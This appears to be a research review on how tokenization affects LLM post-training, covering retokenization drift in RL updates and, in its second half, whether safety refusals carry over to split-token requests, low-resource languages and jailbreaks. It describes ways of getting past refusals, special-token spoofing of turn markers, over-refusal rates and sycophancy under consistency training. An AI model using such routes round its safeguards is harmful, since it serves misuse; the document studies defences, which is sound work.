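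A system can pass the right tokens to the loss and still have the wrong context. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,402 training samples and found no re-encoded tokens among those they trained on. But where the next prompt contained a re-encoded copy of the model's output, their system kept the original tokens as context, which is the mistake described above. They also report that the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities fell from 0.021 to 0.013, but they introduced another fix at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from keeping the tokens.

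### Measuring the effect on one update

Dong and Qin measured how much retokenizing the same text can change an update. They computed two updates from a batch of eight rollouts, using the same starting weights, rewards and advantages for both. One update used the tokens the model had sampled, nearly all of them canonical, and the other used the same rollouts with some tokens split in two.

Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes that the two updates make to the trained weights. The distance between them is

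c = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ / (½(‖Δ₁‖ + ‖Δ₂‖)).

For two updates of equal length, the distance is 0 if they are identical, √2 (about 1.41) if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

The distance alone does not tell us whether an effect is large, since updates vary a lot from batch to batch anyway. The researchers therefore computed a third update on a different batch from the same task, using its original tokens. Their main measure is

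R = (average distance after splitting tokens) / (average distance to a different batch).

If R is 1, splitting tokens moves the update as far as replacing all the data.

Most of the experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers, using LoRA. Splitting one random token in each rollout, or about one token in 25, gave an R of 0.556. The average distance between different batches was 1.160, so splitting moved the update by about 0.64. For updates of equal length, this is an angle of about 38 degrees, compared with 71 degrees for different batches. (The angles are new calculations from the published figures.)

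That is a large change for such a small edit, especially since Qwen2.5 already writes each digit as its own token. The edit could therefore only split other parts of the output, such as the words around the answer.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Splitting more tokens moved the update further in all four models:

| Model | R, 3% of tokens split | R, 10% split | R, about a third split |
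|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The first few splits have a disproportionate effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting 3% of tokens had half the effect of splitting a third. Sensitivity showed no clear trend with model size. Llama was the least sensitive, but with only one Llama model tested, it is unclear whether its vocabulary or something else is the reason. On GSM8K math problems, the average R for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.655, slightly below its 0.717 on addition at the same three doses.

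R also varied with the location of the split. With one split per rollout, R was 0.715 when the split was in the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 when it was in the latest. An early split changes the context of more tokens, but this may not explain the difference, because the share of tokens after the first split predicted R less well than the share of tokens split. The earliest and latest tokens are also different words with different probabilities, so the comparison does not isolate position.

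Part of the effect comes from the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the weights. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however small its gradient. A tiny edit that changes a gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative can therefore reverse that weight's full step. Without the optimizer, R for one random split fell from 0.556 to 0.426. The gap between early and late splits widened, with R at 0.614 for early splits and 0.268 for late ones.

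Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter also made the update less sensitive. R averaged 0.511 with full fine-tuning and 0.764 with LoRA across six amounts of splitting.

Dong and Qin tried five training objectives, which differ in how they weight tokens, adjust for length and limit large changes. The distance *c* ranged from 0.883 to 0.972 with LoRA and from 0.697 to 0.870 with full fine-tuning. The simplest objective, which multiplies the log-probability of each whole rollout by its advantage, was the least sensitive in both cases. They used it for their other measurements, so they did not pick the objective that would make the effect look largest.

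### Whether the effects add up

If splitting tokens pushed each update in a random direction, the effects would largely cancel over many batches. To test this, the researchers computed the displacement *d* for each batch, meaning the difference between its original and split updates. Their alignment measure is

ρ = (average of dᵢ · dⱼ over pairs of batches) / (average of ‖dᵢ‖² over batches).

ρ is 0 if the displacements have no common direction and 1 if they are identical. With LoRA, ρ was 0.026 when 3% of tokens were split, 0.067 at 10% and 0.145 at about a third. Splitting only the earliest possible token in each rollout gave 0.160. Replacing the batch, the control, gave 0.011. The control value varied enough between runs that the 3% result could be noise, but the larger values are clearly above it.

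Even a weak common direction matters over many updates. The sum of N displacements has a length of about

‖d‖ · √(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.145, the sum of the displacements from 100 batches would be about 39 times as large as a single displacement. If the displacements had no common direction, the sum would be about 10 times as large.

This calculation assumes that the direction stays the same as the model changes, which the study did not test. Displacements still shared a direction at later checkpoints, with ρ falling from 0.145 to about 0.09, but that direction may have changed between checkpoints.

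Larger batches average out the random differences between rollouts but not their shift in the common direction. The researchers predict that R for one random split per rollout would double at about 650 rollouts per batch. They did not test this prediction, which relies on simplifying assumptions about the updates.

### Why reweighting does not solve the problem in a simple model

Dong and Qin proved that, in a simple model, no choice of per-token weights gives an update the same effect whichever tokenization it uses, unless the weights prevent any update at all.

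The model writes strings of two characters, each *a* or *b*. One tokenization has a token for each whole string, so the model makes a single choice among *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. The other has a token for each character, so the model chooses a first character and then a second. Both versions start with the same probabilities for the four strings. The numbers here are invented:

| String | Probability |
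|---|---|
| aa | 0.1 |
| ab | 0.4 |
| ba | 0.3 |
| bb | 0.2 |

Suppose the model samples *ab* and the trainer reinforces it.

**Whole-string tokens.** All four strings compete in one softmax. An update of size λ lowers the score of every other string by λ times its probability. With λ = 0.5, the score of *ba* falls by 0.15 and that of *bb* by 0.10. At the start, *ba* was 1.5 times as likely as *bb*. Afterwards it is only about 1.43 times as likely. In general,

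change in log(p(ba)/p(bb)) = λ(p(bb) − p(ba)).

With single-character tokens, the trainer updates the probabilities of the first character and of the second character after *a*. It doesn't update the probabilities after *b*, because the sampled string doesn't start with *b*. Those probabilities alone determine the ratio of *ba* to *bb*, so the ratio stays at exactly 1.5, whatever weights the trainer uses.

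The two versions can agree only if the ratio also stays the same with whole-string tokens, which requires λ = 0. The whole-string version then does not change at all, so the character version can match it only if its updates are also zero.

The argument covers any choice of weights, including those that adjust for length, use ratios of old to new probabilities, or limit large changes. The exception is when *ba* and *bb* are equally likely, because the ratio then stays the same in both versions and matching updates can exist. But a general rule would have to work from any starting probabilities, and if its weights vary continuously with those probabilities, they have to be zero everywhere.

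The proof applies to a model with a separate table of scores for each tokenization. In a neural network, the same weights determine every choice, so reinforcing *b* after *a* also affects what the model writes after *b*. The theorem shows that no formula that only changes the size of each token's update can work in general, but it does not rule out a useful correction for a real language model. The evidence about real models comes from experiments, in which all five objectives left a substantial difference.

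### Accuracy after training

A large change in one update doesn't necessarily make the final model worse, since updates on two different batches also differ a lot and both can be useful. To test the effect on the final model, Dong and Qin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K problems in 18 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair used the same 768 rollouts in the same order, but one trained on the original tokens (the canonical arm) and the other on a version with a tenth of the tokens split.

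The canonical arm finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. If neither arm were better, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative.

The researchers had planned to exclude any pair in which the canonical arm scored below 10%. This rule removes two pairs and raises the canonical arm's average advantage to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But it removes poor results only for the canonical arm, which biases the comparison in that arm's favour, and both excluded pairs had favoured the split version. The researchers give more weight to the result from all 18 pairs, which seems right.

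Training is also very noisy at this scale. In 16 other pairs, where both runs used the original tokens and differed only in data order, the differences in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. At that level, an average over 18 pairs would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The researchers chose 18 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller one.

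The run on the original tokens also finished ahead in 82 of 112 earlier comparisons, behind in 25 and tied in five. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the 18 pairs because the runs used different tasks, objectives and amounts of splitting, and the researchers had not planned them as a single test.

In every case, the model trained on a fixed set of rollouts generated before training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would keep generating new rollouts during training. Errors could then build up because each update affects the next rollouts, or the model could correct them by learning from its new attempts.

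### How much this matters in practice

These experiments split at least 3% of tokens, almost 40 times the highest rate at which re-encoding changed tokens in the researchers' own audit of model outputs. R does not shrink in proportion to the number of splits, so we cannot estimate the real effect by dividing the measured one by 40.

Another limitation is that the experiments split canonical tokens into unusual ones, while real re-encoding mostly joins unusual tokens into canonical ones. Splitting may be more disruptive because it trains the model on sequences it would rarely write. The rollouts had too few places to join tokens for a proper comparison, but in the few batches where joining was possible, it changed the update by a similar amount per changed token.

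*AT²PO* (2026) reports a much more serious problem. When its developers reproduced an earlier method for training search agents, several runs with Qwen3 models collapsed early in training. The paper attributes this mainly to retokenization drift, and training became stable once the developers kept the sampled tokens, but it does not report how many tokens had changed. The earlier method's software also re-encoded the entire conversation, including the search results. As Hugging Face explains, this loses track of which tokens the model wrote, so the training software has to work out the boundaries again. A mistake in those boundaries could train the model on the wrong part of the conversation, which would do far more damage than splitting a few words differently.

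Re-encoding that leaves the text unchanged is therefore probably a minor problem for short English answers. It could matter more for long outputs or in languages where models write more non-canonical tokens. Keeping the sampled tokens is still better, since it takes little effort and also prevents the more serious changes to the text.

### What this implies for invariance

None of these studies measured whether re-encoding changes a model's invariance to tokenization. What follows is an inference from how the updates work.

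Re-encoding should reduce writer invariance slightly, because it credits the canonical tokenization for answers that the model wrote with a different one. In the earlier example with a common canonical answer and a rare non-canonical copy, one step with re-encoding would lower the copy's probability from 5% to 4.6%, compared with 4.8% without it.

Re-encoding also prevents the model from learning that one tokenization works better than another. The trainer receives the canonical tokens whichever tokens the model wrote, so it cannot reward a non-canonical token that leads to more correct answers or directly discourage one that leads to mistakes.

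Keeping the sampled tokens removes this obstacle, although training can still favour the more common tokenization when both work equally well.

The effect on reader invariance is probably smaller, because re-encoding removes only the little practice the model would get from reading its own non-canonical tokens. Even if the model trained on its original tokens, it will read re-encoded versions of its replies in later turns after training if a chat service stores them as text.

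A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same settings, one on the tokens it sampled and the other on a re-encoding of its sampled text. Researchers could then compare how often each copy writes non-canonical tokens and how accurately it answers retokenized prompts. A language such as Turkish would be a good choice because models write non-canonical tokens in it often enough for researchers to detect a difference.

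## Whether safety training carries over to unseen tokenizations

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests with the same methods they use in the rest of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, training minimizes

loss = average of −log p(y | τ(x)), over pairs of a harmful request x and a refusal y,

where τ(x) is the canonical tokenization of the request. No other tokenization appears in the formula, so two models could have exactly the same loss and still respond differently to retokenized requests. Whether a model refuses those requests depends on how it generalizes.

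Safety training data leaves out nearly every harmful request that users will type, yet models refuse many of those requests, so a tokenization's absence from the data is not enough reason to expect failure. But understanding might generalize further than refusal, because pretraining teaches a model to read many odd forms of text, while safety training is much smaller and covers fewer forms. A model might therefore understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

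### Why refusals might carry over

If the early layers turn split words back into the usual ones, the later layers should receive nearly the same information under any tokenization, and the model should still refuse harmful requests. This works only if the model rebuilds the words before the layers that determine whether it refuses.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, provide evidence on when that decision happens. They averaged a model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, once over harmful requests and once over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a harmfulness direction v. The harmfulness score of a request with hidden state h is then

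s = h · v.

Removing this direction reduced refusals most at layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Models usually join the pieces of a split word well before these layers. But when words are split into single characters, Llama-3.2-3B recovers most of them only in its middle to late layers, which may be too late to trigger a refusal. Gemma-2-9B recovers them early. If this account is right, character-level tokenization should weaken refusals less in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.2-3B.

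Reassembly is incomplete, however. Jain and colleagues found that the hidden state at the last token of the prompt still depends on the tokenization after pretraining, and this is the position where Aziz and colleagues read the harmfulness score. If x is the displacement that retokenization causes, the new score is

s(t) = s(t₀) + x · v.

Only the part of the displacement along v changes the score. With 4,096 components in a hidden state, a displacement of length L in a random direction typically has a component of only about L/64 along v. A large displacement could therefore leave the score almost unchanged, while a much smaller one pointing directly against v could prevent a refusal. A consistent displacement is more worrying because it would move the score in the same direction for most tokenizations of a request. Jain and colleagues measured a base model on programming problems, so their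 results do not show which way the displacement points for harmful requests.

Refusals do not always carry over to other tokenizations. Dong and Qin cite earlier work in which models refused unsafe requests in canonical form but answered them when they were tokenized non-canonically. This finding does not show how often refusals fail on randomly drawn tokenizations, or why.

### Evidence from other languages and from typos

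Researchers have studied translation much more than retokenization as a test of whether refusals generalize. Aziz and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused:

| Model | Ten high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
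| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher for harmfulness than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request that scores above 3. If harmful requests average 5 in English and 2 in Swahili, and harmless ones average 0 and −2, the model separates them almost as well in Swahili but refuses far fewer of the harmful ones. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states restored many of the refusals, but not all.

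Retokenization could have the same effect, and researchers could check for it with the same score. The comparison with translation is loose, though, because translation changes every word and a model may handle a low-resource language poorly, whereas retokenizing an English request leaves its text unchanged.

A missing refusal also does not always mean that the model complied. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared the refusals of four open-weight models in English and Somali. For three of them, most Somali replies were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify. A model that handles character-level prompts badly could produce similar replies.

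Other results are more encouraging. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They trained the models to refuse again, using DPO, and measured how often they gave harmful answers in 12 European languages:

| Model | Before training | Trained in English only | Trained in all 12 languages |
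|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

On average, training in English removed most harmful answers in the other languages, but some large gaps remained. The 70B model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of requests in English and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training the 70B model in all 12 languages nearly closed these gaps, although that training set was also 12 times as large. The smaller model did slightly better when trained in English alone.

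These models had already learned to refuse, so DPO may have reactivated refusal behavior that already covered several languages. Training a model to refuse something new could transfer less well. Every training example also paired a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred response, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

Typos would be a closer comparison, but Jain and colleagues did not test how they affect refusals. On programming problems, their model performed better with typos than with random tokenizations. If refusals follow the same pattern, a model that reliably refuses misspelled requests could still fail to refuse retokenized ones.

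### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation for failed refusals is that the safety data was narrow. The model learned to refuse requests in their canonical tokenization, and what it learned depends partly on those tokens. The language results fit this reasonably well, since broader training data helped the 70B model where English data had left gaps.

Another possible explanation is that tuned models treat split words as misspelled, as Zheng and colleagues propose. The models might then focus on working out what the user meant and give less weight to whether they should help. This would matter mainly if the safety data contained few misspelled requests, so it may be a special case of the safety data being too narrow. Direct evidence that models confuse splitting with misspelling is weak.

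Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. In their tests, the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A base model already learns from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching it only to start one.

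The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply. People who write example responses do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always begins with a refusal rarely samples any other beginning, so it gets little practice at changing course.

Newer studies partly support this view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the response with an apology led the base version of Olmo-3-7B to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to stop a Python process, as well as harmful ones. Starting with "Okay" made its refusals more selective. The first tokens can therefore affect which requests a model refuses as well as how many.

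*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identified 50 tokens, such as *cannot* and *assistant*, that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B favours more than the base version does when responding to harmful requests. Making these tokens more likely cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. But banning the 50 tokens entirely raised the rate only to 41.5%, so most of the model's safe responses evidently did not depend on them.

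Shallow alignment would make refusals sensitive to small changes in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because the model computes its first output token from that state. The same change could affect some requests much more than others. Suppose retokenization lowers the log-odds of an initial refusal by 3. If the model begins with a refusal 95% of the time after the canonical prompt, that rate falls to about 49%, but a rate of 99.9% falls only to about 98%.

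This explains how a small disturbance could have a large effect, but not why retokenization would favour compliance. Narrow safety data could explain that, so both accounts may be right. They suggest different checks:

- If narrow data is the main cause, adding retokenized requests to the safety data should restore most refusals, without any change to the responses.
- If misspelling is the cause, typos that break a request into about as many tokens should weaken refusals by a similar amount.
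- If refusals are shallow, most of the difference between canonical and retokenized requests should be in the first few output tokens. Starting the response with a refusal should then make the rest of it safe under either tokenization.

### Who can supply non-canonical requests

Retokenizing a request usually requires running an open-weight model, and it adds little to what a determined person can already do with one. For example, the Llama models in the multilingual experiment were public versions with refusals removed, which anyone can download. Failed refusals on retokenized requests therefore matter more as evidence of how narrowly safety training generalizes than as a new route to misuse. They could also affect honest developers who change a model's tokenizer after safety training.

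The model's own output can also contain non-canonical tokens. These might lead it into unsafe behaviour during a long chain of thought, but this is only a conjecture. The model normally reads the user's request in its canonical tokenization, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so the crucial first tokens of a refusal would come after any non-canonical tokens in the reasoning. Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing how often the model refuses after a chain of thought with non-canonical tokens and after the same text in canonical tokenization.

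### Restoring the canonical tokens

A service can remove non-canonical tokens from a request by decoding it and encoding it again:

t → τ(κ(t)).

Input canonicalization decodes the input tokens to text and re-encodes that text with the standard tokenizer, so every tokenization of a text gets the same response, apart from random sampling. It takes almost no compute and needs no training. A service that accepts only text already does it.

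The software must treat the user's text as ordinary text throughout. Otherwise, when a message spells out the name of a special token, the software could convert that name into the real token, as happened in Dong and Qin's audit. A user could then imitate the markers that separate conversation turns.

Canonicalization has other limits. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip it. After a change of tokenizer, the new standard tokens may differ from those in the safety data, and re-encoding with the new tokenizer doesn't remove that mismatch. Canonicalizing the model's own output is also harder, because the model must recompute its hidden states from the first changed token onwards.

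A separate safety filter that runs on the decoded text offers similar protection. It uses its own tokenizer, so it gets the same tokens however the user split the request. The filter can still misclassify the text, but retokenization doesn't make this more likely.

### Varied tokenizations in safety data

Of these approaches, only training the model itself could still work when someone else runs the software. The simplest way to do this is to add copies of each harmful request to the training data with other tokenizations, and keep the refusal in its canonical tokenization.

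The data would also need harmless requests tokenized in the same ways. If every retokenized example ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse anything with unusual tokens. The best harmless examples would be those that look dangerous, such as the question about stopping a Python process, because responding to them correctly depends on what the request means.

It is uncertain how well safety training on varied tokenizations would carry over to unseen ones, because experiments with this kind of training had mixed results and did not involve refusals. Even where the training worked best, the model still did much worse on some tokenizations than on others. An average refusal rate could hide a similar gap.

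Qi and colleagues suggest changing the training responses too. They trained models on responses that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which made the models more robust to several ways of getting around safety training. If retokenization works partly because refusals are shallow, this training should help even when the data contains no retokenized requests.

### Consistency training

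Another approach is to train the model to respond to every tokenization as it responds to the canonical one. This is a form of consistency training, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines as training a model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. In most studies, one input is a clean prompt and the others add something the model should ignore, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The method suits tokenization unusually well because all tokenizations of a prompt encode the same text, and the best response is nearly always the same.

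In the simplest version, the original model writes a response y to the canonical prompt t₀. Training then minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(y | t), over alternative tokenizations t of the same prompt.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). A jailbreak hides a harmful request in text that makes the model less likely to refuse, such as a role-play. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to jailbreaks as it responded to the same requests without the added text, and the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

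They also tried matching the model's hidden states instead of its responses:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t₀)‖², over layers and matching positions,

where h₀ is the hidden state in the original model. Two tokenizations usually have different lengths, so most positions have no obvious match. Irpan and colleagues solved a similar problem by using only the tokens that both prompts have at the end. In a chat, these always include the template's tokens after the user's message, just before the model begins its answer. The same method could therefore work for retokenized requests.

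Matching responses stopped more jailbreaks but led to more unnecessary refusals. Averaged over two benchmarks in each column, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Training | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Answers to harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Matching responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |

The researchers did not try to limit unnecessary refusals in these experiments, and they expect that adding suitable harmless examples would help.

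Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use responses that the model samples during training instead of a fixed set. Applied to tokenization, their loss is the divergence between the responses to two tokenizations:

loss = KL(p(· | t) ‖ p₀(· | t₀)) = average of Σ [log p(yᵢ | t, earlier yⱼ) − log p₀(yᵢ | t₀, earlier yⱼ)].

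The sum is over the tokens of a response y, and the average is over responses that the current model samples given t. The reference p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is zero only if both tokenizations give the same probabilities for every response.

For a simplified example, treat each response as either a refusal or an answer. If the model refuses a request 98% of the time after the canonical tokenization and 60% after another, the loss is

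0.6 log(0.6/0.98) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.02) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Training reduces it by raising the second refusal rate towards 98%.

In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, the fixed-response version lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 28 points. Sampling new responses largely avoided such losses and protected better against jailbreaks that were absent from the training data, but it needs more computation because the model must generate responses throughout training.

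### When consistency makes a model less safe

The loss rewards agreement, whether or not the canonical response is safe. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request only 5% of the time in its canonical tokenization but 40% of the time in another. The loss is then about 0.56 nats, and training reduces it by lowering the second refusal rate to 5%, which makes the model more consistent but less safe.

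Irpan and colleagues warn about this and used only harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain form. For tokenization, a sensible training set would contain harmful requests that the model refuses under canonical tokenization and harmless ones that it answers well. Any mistakes by the judge that selects these requests would end up in the training set.

Consistency training can also change behaviour that it does not target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave in particular ways. Some problems became less common, but sycophancy usually became worse. Scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this rise may come from fine-tuning in general, which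 can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Developers should therefore test a model's safety again after consistency training, as Africa and Mani conclude.

The training may also fail to generalize beyond the forms it covers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore a suggested answer that always came before the question. Most of the four methods they compared worked much less well when the suggestion came after the answer options. In one comparison with suggestions of similar strength, matching hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B removed 82% of the effect of a suggestion placed before the options and 17% of the effect of one placed after them.

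The mechanism that carries the suggestion to the answer also stayed in use. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by the suggestion by resetting a few attention heads to their values without it. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. By analogy, a model trained on requests with only a few split words might still fail on requests split into single characters. The training set should cover a wide range of tokenizations, and the tests should include some finer than any in training.

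Gupta and colleagues also found that their models became less likely to follow suggestions, by about as much for correct ones as for wrong ones. This is less of a problem for tokenization, which rarely carries useful information, but a model trained to ignore tokenization might lose the benefit of better digit grouping in arithmetic.

### An experiment on refusals

Much of this uncertainty exists because no published study seems to have measured, at each stage of post-training, how refusals change as the tokenization gets further from the canonical one. OLMo-2 7B would suit such a study well because a version from each stage is public.

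The requests could come from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar language. Each prompt would be tested with its canonical tokenization and with random ones, grouped into bands by length, up to about three times the canonical length, with several in each band. A band within 5% of the canonical length, like the one Ghosh and Jyothi used, would help separate the effect of unusual token boundaries from that of longer prompts. Random tokenizations are enough to measure how well refusals generalize, so the experiment does not need to search for ones that get past the model's refusals.

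Each reply should count as a refusal, an answer or unclear. These invented results show why all three are necessary:

| Outcome | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests, unclear reply | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 90% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Understands but does not refuse | 50% | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Does not understand | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
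| Refuses anything unusual | 95% | 4% | 1% | 60% |

The two middle rows have the same refusal rates, but only one describes a failure of safety training. The last row would look like an improvement if the test used only harmful requests.

To see how much of each stage's effect reaches other tokenizations, researchers could calculate

carry-over = (rise in refusals of retokenized harmful requests) / (rise in refusals of canonical ones).

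If SFT raised refusals from 10% to 80% on canonical requests and from 10% to 45% on retokenized ones, the carry-over would be 35/70, or 50%. This ratio would be unreliable for a stage that barely changed canonical refusals. With 200 unsafe prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so measuring a small change between DPO and RLVR would require more prompts.

Base models often reply to character-level prompts with nonsense, so the first comparison would mix learning to refuse with learning to reply at all. The harmfulness score would help because it depends on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, not the model's reply. If the score separated harmful from harmless requests equally well under every tokenization while refusals fell, the model would be recognizing the harm but failing to act on it. If the separation disappeared as the splits became finer,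 more refusal training alone would probably not be enough, and the model would first have to get better at reading the requests.
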